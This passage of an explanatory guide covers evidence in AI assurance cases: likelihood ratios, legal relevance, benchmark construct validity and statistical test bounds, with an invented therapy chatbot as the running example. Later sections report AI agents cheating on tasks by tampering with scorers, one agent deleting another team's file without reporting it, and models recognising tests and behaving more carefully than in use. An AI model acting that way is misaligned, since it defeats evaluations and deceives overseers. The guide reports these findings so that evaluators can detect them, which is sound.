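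The number of people who took part can be evidence too. In the invented study from the previous section, 200 service members received an invitation and 40 tried the chatbot. Suppose a turnout this low has a probability of 0.3 if the chatbot is accessible and 0.6 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the turnout alone would lower the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.33. If we add the ratings and treat them as independent of the turnout, the probability rises only to 0.36. So the complete measured claim counts against accessibility, although the average rating by itself counts slightly in favour.

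If the login is so awkward that only enthusiasts persist, it can even raise the ratings, so that high ratings are more likely when the chatbot is inaccessible. Bloomfield and Rushby retell Good's example of evidence that fits a claim but counts against it. The claim is that all ravens are black. We know that we live in one of two worlds, each with a million other birds. One world has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird picked at random turns out to be a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so it is good evidence that not all ravens are black.

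The avatar vote in EC1 has a different selection problem. The researchers showed the avatars to the participants, which removed every obstacle that might have kept them from reaching the chatbot on their own. The participants were also comparing avatars, so one avatar was likely to get the most votes whether or not anybody could get care from the finished product.

### The developer's best reply

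The developer can answer that the friendliness ratings are relevant to access. Many service members avoid care because of stigma. They expect a therapist to judge them, or they feel that asking for help is a weakness. If a friendly avatar makes them less ashamed to start talking, it improves access by removing a barrier to care.

This is a good reply, and it changes the calculation. Suppose the chatbot is inaccessible. The obstacle is either an off-putting avatar that does nothing to reduce stigma or something else, such as the missing login. If it is the avatar, the probability of high friendliness ratings is low, say 0.2. If it is something else, the probability is 0.8, the same as for an accessible chatbot. How relevant the ratings are therefore depends on how likely the avatar is to be the obstacle.

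| Chance that the avatar is the obstacle, if the chatbot is inaccessible | Probability of high ratings if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.26 | 3.1 | 0.75 |
| Certain | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The 1 in 6 row reproduces the original figures for the ratings, so an assessor who chose 0.7 was in effect giving the developer's theory about stigma a one in six chance. Every row uses the same ratings, and only the assessor's confidence in the theory differs.

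The theory is the warrant that the developer left out. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie explain warrants with a toy example in the style of Toulmin. You hear knocking and conclude that your friend is very likely at the door. The knocking supports that conclusion if your friend was due to arrive then, but not on its own. In their machine learning example, a team claims that its model is fair and reports the results of adjusting it to meet a mathematical fairness constraint. The team still needs a warrant that this constraint was the right one, for example that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose it after discussion.

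Whether evidence is relevant therefore depends on both the evidence and the warrant. The same ratings could be relevant at a base where shame keeps people from care and irrelevant at one where the problem is that they don't have a login. The developer has supplied a warrant that explains how the ratings could be relevant, but still needs evidence for that warrant to show that they are.

The stigma warrant has two parts. The first is that stigma keeps these service members from care, which the developer could investigate by asking people who avoid therapists why they do so. The second is that a friendly avatar reduces stigma. To test this, researchers could offer some people a friendly avatar and others a plain one, then count how many in each group start a session. Existing research on stigma and disclosure may help, but the kind of stigma matters. A friendly face might help someone who is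 ashamed to talk, but it would do little for someone who fears that a commander will read the transcript. EC1 would also need revising, since it compares Lisa only with the other avatars, and she could be the friendliest of them and still put people off.

Developers often write the warrant last, after collecting the evidence. Burr and Leslie acknowledge the worry that this produces after-the-fact justifications, but they think a team may have to write out the full argument before it can see whether the evidence is enough. A warrant written late can still be true, but an assessor should ask what the developer would have argued if the ratings had been poor. If the developer would have said that looks don't matter in a therapy tool, the ratings were a weak test of the claim.

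### Relevance in law

Burr and Leslie borrow four legal ideas for assurance cases (relevance, materiality, admissibility and probative value), some of which carry over better than others. They refer readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* for a fuller account.

The legal concept of relevance applies to assurance cases almost unchanged. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. The bar is deliberately low. The committee that drafted the rule quotes the saying "A brick is not a wall", meaning that one item does not have to prove the whole case. In its notes, the committee also describes relevance as a relation between an item of evidence and something to be proved. This description is useful because the relevance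 of an item depends on the question it is used to answer. For example, the organisation had also asked why the developer chose a female avatar, and the avatar vote is obviously relevant to that question, whatever its bearing on C2.

The notes also contain a counterpart to the missing warrant, called "conditional" relevancy. Suppose a party wants to prove that someone received a warning, and offers evidence that another person spoke it aloud. That evidence has no value unless the first person heard the warning.

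Burr and Leslie explain materiality as whether a court can receive a fact, and their example of a relevant but immaterial fact is a breach of contract that both sides accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead calls a fact material if the law makes the outcome depend on it. To win damages for breach of contract, a plaintiff must establish that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that this caused a loss. A breach that the defendant admits is therefore still material, though no longer in dispute.

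If the organisation accepts from the start that the chatbot is free to use, then on Burr and Leslie's reading the developer could treat evidence about cost as immaterial and leave it out. On the stricter reading, cost is still part of what accessibility means, so the case should record the evidence briefly. The stricter reading seems better, because people who see the case later, such as a regulator or a second customer, have not agreed that the chatbot is free.

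Materiality also helps explain the objection, described by Burr and Powell, that the avatar ratings are irrelevant. An organisation that raises this objection can accept that the ratings are relevant to something else while arguing that friendliness is not material to the claim. The warrant about stigma is an attempt to make it material.

Admissibility rules can exclude evidence even when it is relevant and material. The usual example is hearsay, where a witness repeats what someone else said outside court. An assurance case has no judge to enforce such rules, but a buyer could announce some in advance, such as disregarding tests of any version other than the one on sale. Legal rules often exclude only some uses of the evidence. A court may let a witness repeat a statement to prove that someone made it, but not to prove that it was true. Similarly, an organisation could accept the avatar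 vote as a reason for choosing Lisa but not as proof of access.

Probative value is a matter of degree, whereas legal relevance is normally all or nothing. If half of all suspects have blood type A, finding that type at the scene gives a likelihood ratio of 2 for a suspect who has it. If only a quarter have it, the ratio is 4. Both matches are relevant, but the rarer match has more probative value. Another view in the legal literature is that probative value also depends on the rest of the evidence. A husband's history of violence has little value if his wife died in a fall on a shopping-mall escalator, but considerable value if she died of injuries at home. Burr and Leslie's advice to judge each item in light of the whole case is close to this view. The friendliness ratings, for example, lose most of their value once the organisation learns that most non-users never received a login.

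Some legal scholars reject the likelihood ratio as a definition of relevance. Ronald Allen gives the example of a defendant who drove to a certain town. The prosecution says he went to commit a murder, and the defence says he went to visit his mother. The drive is equally probable on both accounts, so the ratio is 1, yet courts admit such evidence because it is part of each side's explanation. A common answer is that some material is worth including because it helps people understand the rest. Assurance cases already allow for such material as context. A description of the chatbot's login process belongs there, and is a problem only if the developer attaches it to a claim as support.

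### Where the test can mislead

The probabilities in the worked cases are invented, and in a real case most of them would be educated guesses, so we can vary them to see how much the result changes. Raising the 0.7 for the friendliness ratings from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the probability of the claim from 0.57 to 0.50. Raising the 0.1 for the rise in use from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers it from 0.93 to 0.70. These ranges do not overlap, so the rise in use is the stronger evidence even if every figure is somewhat wrong.

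The test is therefore more useful for ranking evidence than for scoring it. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making numerical scores a rigid criterion, but suggest experimenting with numbers to sharpen an informal judgement. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) asked the same question about each claim but answered in words, partly because they considered the probabilities highly subjective.

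The phrase "if the claim were false" is ambiguous because a claim can be false in many ways. The chatbot might be inaccessible because of the login, the avatar, the language it uses or distrust of its privacy terms. The 0.7 is an average over all of these, weighted by how likely each one is. A developer who compares the claim only with "the chatbot is inaccessible because the avatar puts people off" gets a ratio of 4, while a hostile assessor who compares it only with "the chatbot is inaccessible but likeable" gets a ratio of 1. Their arithmetic is correct, but each has picked a convenient alternative, so both should state which alternatives they considered and how much weight they gave them.

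A British court, for example, convicted Barry George of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando, and the key evidence was a single particle of firearm residue in his coat pocket. The jury heard that such a particle was unlikely to be there if he had not fired the gun, but not how likely it was if he had. An expert later put both probabilities at 1 in 100, which meant the particle did not support either side, and George won his appeal in 2007. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later study of the transcript found that the expert had switched between different pairs of hypotheses, so even the ratio of the two probabilities was meaningless.

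Finally, the ratios of several results can be multiplied only if the results are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Otherwise, many weak results can look like strong evidence. Suppose a developer surveys fifteen groups of users about the same avatar, and each result, taken alone, has a ratio of 1.14. Multiplying the ratios gives 7.4, slightly more than the ratio for the rise in use among people who had avoided care. But the surveys are not independent, because all fifteen miss the people who could not get into the chatbot. After the first good result, another is to be expected whether or not the chatbot is accessible, so its ratio is close to 1.

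Sally Clark was tried in England for murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring the figure was a mistake because it assumed that the deaths were unrelated, when genes or conditions in the home could have contributed to both. The court convicted her, but an appeal later overturned the conviction. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly warns against pooling evidence in assurance cases without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

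American judges may exclude relevant evidence if it is needlessly cumulative. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore went further. He wanted every item to have a "plus value", meaning more than minimal probative value, before a jury could hear it, because he feared that jurors would exaggerate slight matters. His critics replied that this confuses relevance with the practical question of what is worth a court's time. They seem right about the definition, but an assessor facing a thick file also risks giving minor evidence too much weight. A sensible compromise is to accept that a sixteenth friendliness survey may be relevant in principle, but ask the developer to spend the money instead on finding out why 160 people never opened the chatbot.

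## Checking that a test measures what the claim is about

High friendliness ratings barely raise the probability that the chatbot is accessible, because friendliness and accessibility are different properties. Psychologists have long faced this problem, since they test for properties, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. They call such a property a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a test or rating measures the property it is claimed to measure.

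AI developers face the same problem with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve grade-school math word problems, and the metric is the share of the model's answers that exactly match the correct ones. A GSM8K score directly supports only a claim about the task and the metric. To make a useful claim about reasoning, an assessor also needs construct validity, which means that the test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

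### Four checks

Suppose the chatbot's developer replaces the avatar vote with a questionnaire meant to measure accessibility. An assessor can check the questionnaire in four ways.

| Check | What the assessor wants to know | A good result for the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover every important part of the property? | It has questions on ease of use, cost, waiting and stigma |
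| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same property? | Bases with high scores also have many people who finish sessions without help |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other properties? | Scores do not simply follow ratings of friendliness |
| Criterion | Does it predict the outcome that matters? | At bases with high scores, more people who had avoided therapists later get support |

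Terms vary, and Bean and colleagues use "predictive validity" for the prediction of future performance.

The content check takes the least work because it requires only the test items. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items matching a plain description of a use. When they changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", the number of matching items fell sharply, so a high score for "programming" may mostly reflect skill in Python. They also found a failure of convergence, in which some models that ranked near the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism fell almost to the bottom when they had to complete a passage instead.

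Agreement between two measures means little if both have the same flaw. The fifteen friendliness surveys in the previous section would agree almost perfectly, because all of them missed the people who could not get in. Comparing two measures is therefore more useful when the second works differently, for example by using session logs instead of opinions.

The criterion check is closest to what a buyer wants to know, but the developer has to wait for the outcome. If the outcome is already known, the buyer may not need the test. The check is most useful when the developer wants to keep using the quick test on later versions of the system.

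### Separating friendliness from accessibility

The developer could run an experiment as a discriminant check on the friendliness ratings. Suppose it builds four versions of the chatbot that differ in avatar and login, and randomly assigns 200 service members who avoid therapists to each version. The results below are invented.

| Version | Mean friendliness rating among users | Share of the 200 who finish a session without help |
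|---|---|---|
| Friendly avatar, easy login | 4.3 | 62% |
| Friendly avatar, difficult login | 4.4 | 18% |
| Plain avatar, easy login | 3.1 | 58% |
| Plain avatar, difficult login | 3.2 | 15% |

The rating measures friendliness well but is almost useless as a measure of access. Changing the avatar moves the rating by 1.2 points but the completion rate by only three or four percentage points, which could be chance in groups of this size. Changing the login moves the completion rate by more than 40 percentage points but the rating by only 0.1 points, in the opposite direction. Across the four versions, the correlation between the two measures is almost zero.

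The same experiment tests the developer's argument that a friendly avatar reduces stigma. If stigma were the main obstacle, the plain avatar would have cut the completion rate substantially. Even then, the ratings would not measure access, because hardly anyone can use a friendly avatar if the login is broken.

The developer might instead add the question "How accessible did you find the chatbot?" to the rating form. The wording now matches the claim, but people who like a product often rate it highly on everything. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this in 1959, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for AI. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and check whether results agree more when they share a property or when they share a method. Here, they could measure both friendliness and accessibility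 on the form and by observing sessions. If the form's accessibility scores correlate more strongly with its friendliness scores than with the observed accessibility, the new question mostly measures people's general opinion of the chatbot.

### A trial in which the task felt easier but accuracy fell

The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, ran a trial in November 2023 that shows how opinions can differ from outcomes. Participants used a government website to answer three questions about a health problem and three about a rent increase, with or without a chatbot. The chatbots are now old, so the trial is weak evidence of what current ones can do. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) reports results for five randomly assigned groups. The cartoon chatbot appears to be the one that BIT labelled "Friendly".

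| Group | Participants | Found the information friendly | Did not find the experience challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 1,090 | 87% | 62% |
| Basic chatbot in a pop-up | 1,026 | 89% | 67% |
| Cartoon chatbot in a pop-up | 1,014 | 88% | 64% |
| Whole-page chatbot | 975 | 87% | 69% |
| Whole-page chatbot with a notice about AI risks | 914 | 88% | 68% |

Overall, people with access to a chatbot found the task easier but answered less accurately than people without one. A developer who reported only how easy the task felt would have made the tool look helpful, even though it lowered average accuracy. The cartoon also did not make the information seem noticeably friendlier.

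About 40% of the people who saw a chatbot sent it a message, and they were more accurate than those who did not. BIT warns that this may be self-selection, since very engaged people might have used the chatbot more and also done better without it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence about the effect of offering a chatbot. However, that comparison covers short information tasks, not therapy.

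### What studies of AI benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues examined how often the creators of language-model benchmarks check construct validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by a language model cut those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 for the full review.

Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they were measuring, but almost half of the definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A comparison with other benchmarks of similar phenomena was included in 35.2%, and a comparison with a more realistic setting in 31.2%. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity.

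The precise percentages are somewhat uncertain. When second reviewers coded 46 of the articles, their agreement with the first averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark without evidence of validity may also still be good, but an assessor can't assume that somebody has already checked a published benchmark. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

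Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test the benchmarks themselves. Seventeen of the benchmarks were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 were meant to measure aspects of safety such as bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too close together and four with formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order.

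The capability benchmarks generally ranked the models similarly. But knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other, so the two labels may not refer to different abilities. The safety benchmarks, by contrast, often agreed only weakly with others under the same label, whether that label was bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content. Some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders.

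The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can measure the wrong thing. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

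Sharing a scoring method, such as multiple choice or grading by another language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. The rating form on which every answer reflects general opinion has the same problem.

Some benchmarks passed, including OR-Bench, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests. It fitted its own label much better than any of the capability labels that Desai and colleagues tried.

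These correlations alone can't establish whether a test is valid. The analysis does not remove general ability, so knowledge and reasoning scores may rise together simply because strong models are good at both. Valid measures can also correlate weakly. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, combines five signs that need not go together. Accessibility is probably similar. A chatbot can work well with a screen reader and still have a long waiting list, so a weak correlation between subclaims A1 (use) and A2 (cost and waiting) would not show that either measure is bad. The convergent check should therefore compare measures of the same subclaim.

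### From a test score to a deployed system

Even a valid test covers only the cases in it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides the reasoning from a score to a conclusion into smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. Suppose the chatbot responds appropriately to 96% of 500 test messages from people in crisis.

| Inference | Step from the 96% score | Conditions |
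|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | To further messages of the same kind | The model is independent of the test messages; the messages are independent samples from one source; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | To other tests of crisis response | Performance holds up on related tasks and data; the score is informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualisation | To crisis response in general | The task captures what matters; the messages represent the relevant kinds of crisis; the scoring reflects a good response |
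| Predictability | To the best that any system could do | The models tried are varied enough and the dataset is large enough; the data include the relevant features |
| Decision | To a rule such as "license it if the score is above 95%" | The rule reflects benefits and harms; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

Some arguments don't need all five inferences. For example, the organisation needs the predictability inference only if the developer argues that no chatbot could do better than 96%.

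The image-recognition benchmark ImageNet shows why the steps need separate evidence. When researchers recreated it with new images, following the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model will be right. In an assurance case, a ranking can help a buyer choose between two chatbots, but a claim such as A1, that at least 90% of disabled users can finish a session, is about an absolute level, which a ranking doesn't measure.

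### Why two sound inferences may not join

An assessor might find every step in an argument sound and still be wrong to accept it. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from legal research. In one study, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant texts. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that searches a legal database. These results do not show that the reviewed memos will be correct, because the first study did not test searching and the second counted only fabricated citations. If the application misses an important case on one request in five, both results can be true while a fifth of the final memos have a serious defect.

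Similarly, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds finds such gaps by comparing the end of one inference with the start of the next on five points: the object, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here is that comparison for two invented studies of the chatbot. In the first, 95% of service members finish a session without help. In the second, most people who use it become more willing to seek care.

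| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 3, with a military login | Version 2, with no login |
| Population | Service members | University students |
| Conditions | Test phones, with a researcher present | Own phones, alone |
| Outcome | Finishing one session | Finishing six sessions, then seeking care |
| Period | March 2026 | Autumn 2024 |

Nothing matches, so the developer can't combine the studies to predict how many service members will seek care. For each difference, the developer needs either evidence that it doesn't matter or a new study that removes it.

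Matching on all five points is still not enough. Reynolds adds two requirements: the assumptions behind the two inferences must be compatible, and any uncertainty or shared data must carry over from one to the next. The relevant formula, for a benchmark score *B*, a draft outcome *D* and a final outcome *Z* after review, is:

```
P(Z | B)  =  sum over d of  P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)
```

A study of reviewers usually estimates P(Z | D), how often a defect survives review, without separating the drafts by the system that produced them. The formula requires P(Z | D, B), which may differ between systems with high and low scores.

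Suppose system A scores higher on the benchmark and produces 10 defective drafts per 100 memos, while system B produces 30. Reviewers catch 36 of the 40 defects, or 90%. If that rate applied to both systems, one defect per 100 memos would remain for A and three for B. But if A's defects are mostly missing cases, which are hard to notice, the reviewers might catch only 6 of its 10. If B's are invented citations, they might catch all 30. Four defects would then remain for A and none for B, the reverse of the predicted order.

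Reynolds accepts that existing theories of validity have room for these assumptions. The comparison is useful mainly because different people often produce the studies, and nobody is responsible for connecting them. In an assurance case, the natural place for that connection is a sideclaim. A buyer can also avoid the problem by measuring the final outcome directly in its own setting. This would not show that the benchmark predicts anything, but the buyer would no longer need to rely on it for prediction.

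### High scores and real work

The gap between benchmarks and work remains even for the newest models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But when Epoch gave them and four other models tasks from its own work, none of the six met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

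*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders of an earlier round in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. It suggests that benchmark results differ from performance at work because benchmark designers often calibrate against earlier AI systems instead of people and choose tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. An overall score can also hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

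The October round of Epoch's work test used only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so another employer might get different results. But the work test is clearly the better evidence for a claim about research work at Epoch.

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That run would have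 passed a test that measured only free space.

Given a cheating rate of 62.8%, an assessor should ask for a sample of full records of what the agent did, as well as the scores. Automated checks of those records help but can miss cases, which is why the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the cheating its monitor detected as a lower bound. The 62.8% rate does not show what share of the model's passes on other tests are false, because opportunities to cheat vary and some cheating fails.

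### Training on the test and recognising it

If a model has seen the test items in training, a high score may reflect memory. This breaks the first condition for generalisation, that the model is independent of the test data. Test items can end up in the training data by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are public online. Developers can also get a similar effect by training on examples that closely resemble the test items.

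*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a case where outsiders had trouble ruling this out. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created, and used it to advertise its o3 model in 2024. The two organisations kept the partnership secret until the release, and OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but a buyer had to rely on its promise. Results on a separate, private set of problems would have been better evidence. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. For the chatbot, the organisation could write its own crisis messages and show them to the developer only after the test.

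New test items do not help if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. It might detect artificial wording, an unusually neat scenario or instructions that no real user would give, and respond more carefully than usual. The score would then overstate how carefully it behaves in deployment. Testers can make test messages more realistic and vary these cues to see whether the model's behaviour changes. After a limited launch, they can also compare test results with real conversations, provided users have consented. If the chatbot offered a crisis line in 96% of test conversations that called for one but in only 80% of similar real ones, the organisation should rely on the 80% figure.

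## Judging whether there is enough evidence

A test can be relevant and valid but still not provide enough evidence for a claim. The developer may have run too few trials, tested only part of what the claim covers, or used methods that aren't rigorous enough given the harm a mistake would cause. These problems need different remedies. For example, more test messages would help if there were too few, but not if they all came from an unrepresentative group of people.

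### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the developer claims that the chatbot mishandles fewer than 1% of messages from people in crisis. The developer tests it on 300 messages and finds no failures. The true failure rate is probably not zero, so the assessor needs to know how high it could be before 300 tests without a failure would be surprising.

If each message has a probability *p* of failure and the outcomes are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

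```
(1 − p)^n        =  0.05
n × ln(1 − p)    =  ln(0.05)  ≈  −3
p                ≈  3 / n        (since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, which barely supports the developer's claim. A claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the test turns up any failures, the developer needs more trials to support the same claim.

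| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Trials for "below 1%" | Trials for "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 475 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 775 | 78,000 |

The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1% would get through 300 messages without a failure only about one time in 20. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. A developer who tests 14 versions with a 1% failure rate has a better than even chance that at least one passes, so an assessor should ask how many test runs the developer made but did not report. The test also often fails chatbots that meet the limit. One that fails on 0.5% of messages, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of a clean run. A developer who expects a few failures should therefore plan a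 larger test instead of adding trials until the figures look right.

Ordinary scores have the same uncertainty. The chatbot in the previous section responded appropriately to 480 of 500 test messages, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 97%, so this result doesn't establish that the chatbot meets a rule such as "license it if the score is above 95%".

### How AI testing breaks the assumptions

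The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, that the system stays the same and that the testers notice every failure. Tests of AI systems often violate all four of these assumptions.

Testers often write a small set of scenarios and ask a language model for variants of each. Suppose the 300 messages are ten variants of each of 30 scenarios, and the chatbot always handles all ten variants of a scenario the same way. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Sending one message many times has a similar effect, because it shows how much the answers to that message vary but not how the chatbot handles other messages.

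Making tests represent real use is harder. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that its reliability can differ considerably from one user to another. They also explain that a tougher test doesn't solve the problem, because software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under greater stress. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, but a chatbot that copes with a long and harrowing message might still fail on a short one in military slang. Some users will also try to make the chatbot fail, and good results on ordinary messages are weak evidence that it would withstand even an afternoon of deliberate attempts.

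Missed failures also weaken the bound. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 300 trials with no detected failures support a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%. If the grader never recognises some kind of failure, such as a polite reply that discourages the person from seeking help, the test gives no bound on how often that kind occurs.

Cheap computing makes large tests easier to run but doesn't remove these problems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", the part that decides whether each output is correct. A language model could now write 30,000 crisis messages overnight, but an assessor would have to ask whether the simulated people resemble real ones and whether the grader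 judges the replies correctly.

### What testing alone cannot show

For the most demanding claims, even a perfect test takes too long. The best-known requirement in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper is that certain aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

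They ask what an observer should conclude after running a program for *t₀* hours without a failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is:

```
P(no failure in the next t hours)  =  t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the program will run for another 1,000 without failing. The observer can be 95% confident only about the next 53 hours or so. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable needs less testing, but then the conclusion rests mostly on that belief. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and concludes that the program has a 50% chance of running a million hours without failing must have almost believed that before the test.

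Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns as well, because faults that often cause failures show up first and each remaining one takes longer to find. In one command and control system, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

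A developer may point to its record instead. If all of its previous *n* products met the required standard, and the assessor had no prior opinion, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that probability is 90%, so there is still a one in ten chance that the next product won't meet the standard. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

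Other authors have often cited the paper for a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they had not set one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its developers can collect. They had argued that an organisation facing such a limit can deploy the system with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or openly accept a less demanding requirement, at least at first. Combining tests with other evidence can support stronger claims, though in their view not the most extreme ones. No number of clean trials supports a claim of *no* risk, because 3/*n* never reaches zero.

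### Evidence that covers only part of the claim

In the Alan Turing Institute's privacy example, an app collects no personal data but still disturbs its users with notifications. The evidence fully supports the property claim directly above it, that the team follows the principle of data minimisation. The gap is one level higher, where the team has reduced privacy to that one principle, and no amount of extra data would close it.

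An assessor can look for such gaps by listing the ways the goal could fail and checking which ones the evidence addresses. The therapy chatbot might fail to respect privacy by collecting more than it needs, keeping transcripts after a user leaves, letting a commander read them, or showing a notification on a phone that someone else can see. An audit of data collection would address only the first of these. The developer might not think of the notification, but a service member who shares a room in barracks probably would. This is a good reason to follow the Institute's advice to involve the people affected when deciding which claims are necessary and sufficient for the goal.

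The evidence can also leave out the people the claim is about. In another of the Institute's examples, a healthcare provider wants to use a system in video consultations to help counsellors understand their patients. The company that built the system says it can detect emotions, but has never tested it on data representative of those patients, who are likely to have mental health problems. The company therefore can't make any claim about how well the system works for them, however large its original test was. The Institute expects the provider to set out what evidence it requires and the thresholds for going ahead.

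### A good average with a failing subgroup

A study can include the right people and still report their results only as part of an average. Suppose 400 service members try the chatbot, and 20 of them use screen readers.

| Group | Finished a session without help | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 380 of 400 | 95% | 92% to 97% |
| Screen-reader users | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
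| Everyone else | 368 of 380 | 97% | 95% to 98% |

The intervals come from the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small groups. Screen-reader users are 5% of the sample but account for eight of the 20 people who could not finish. If the developer reports only the overall completion rate of 95%, a buyer would not learn that the chatbot fails for two in five screen-reader users.

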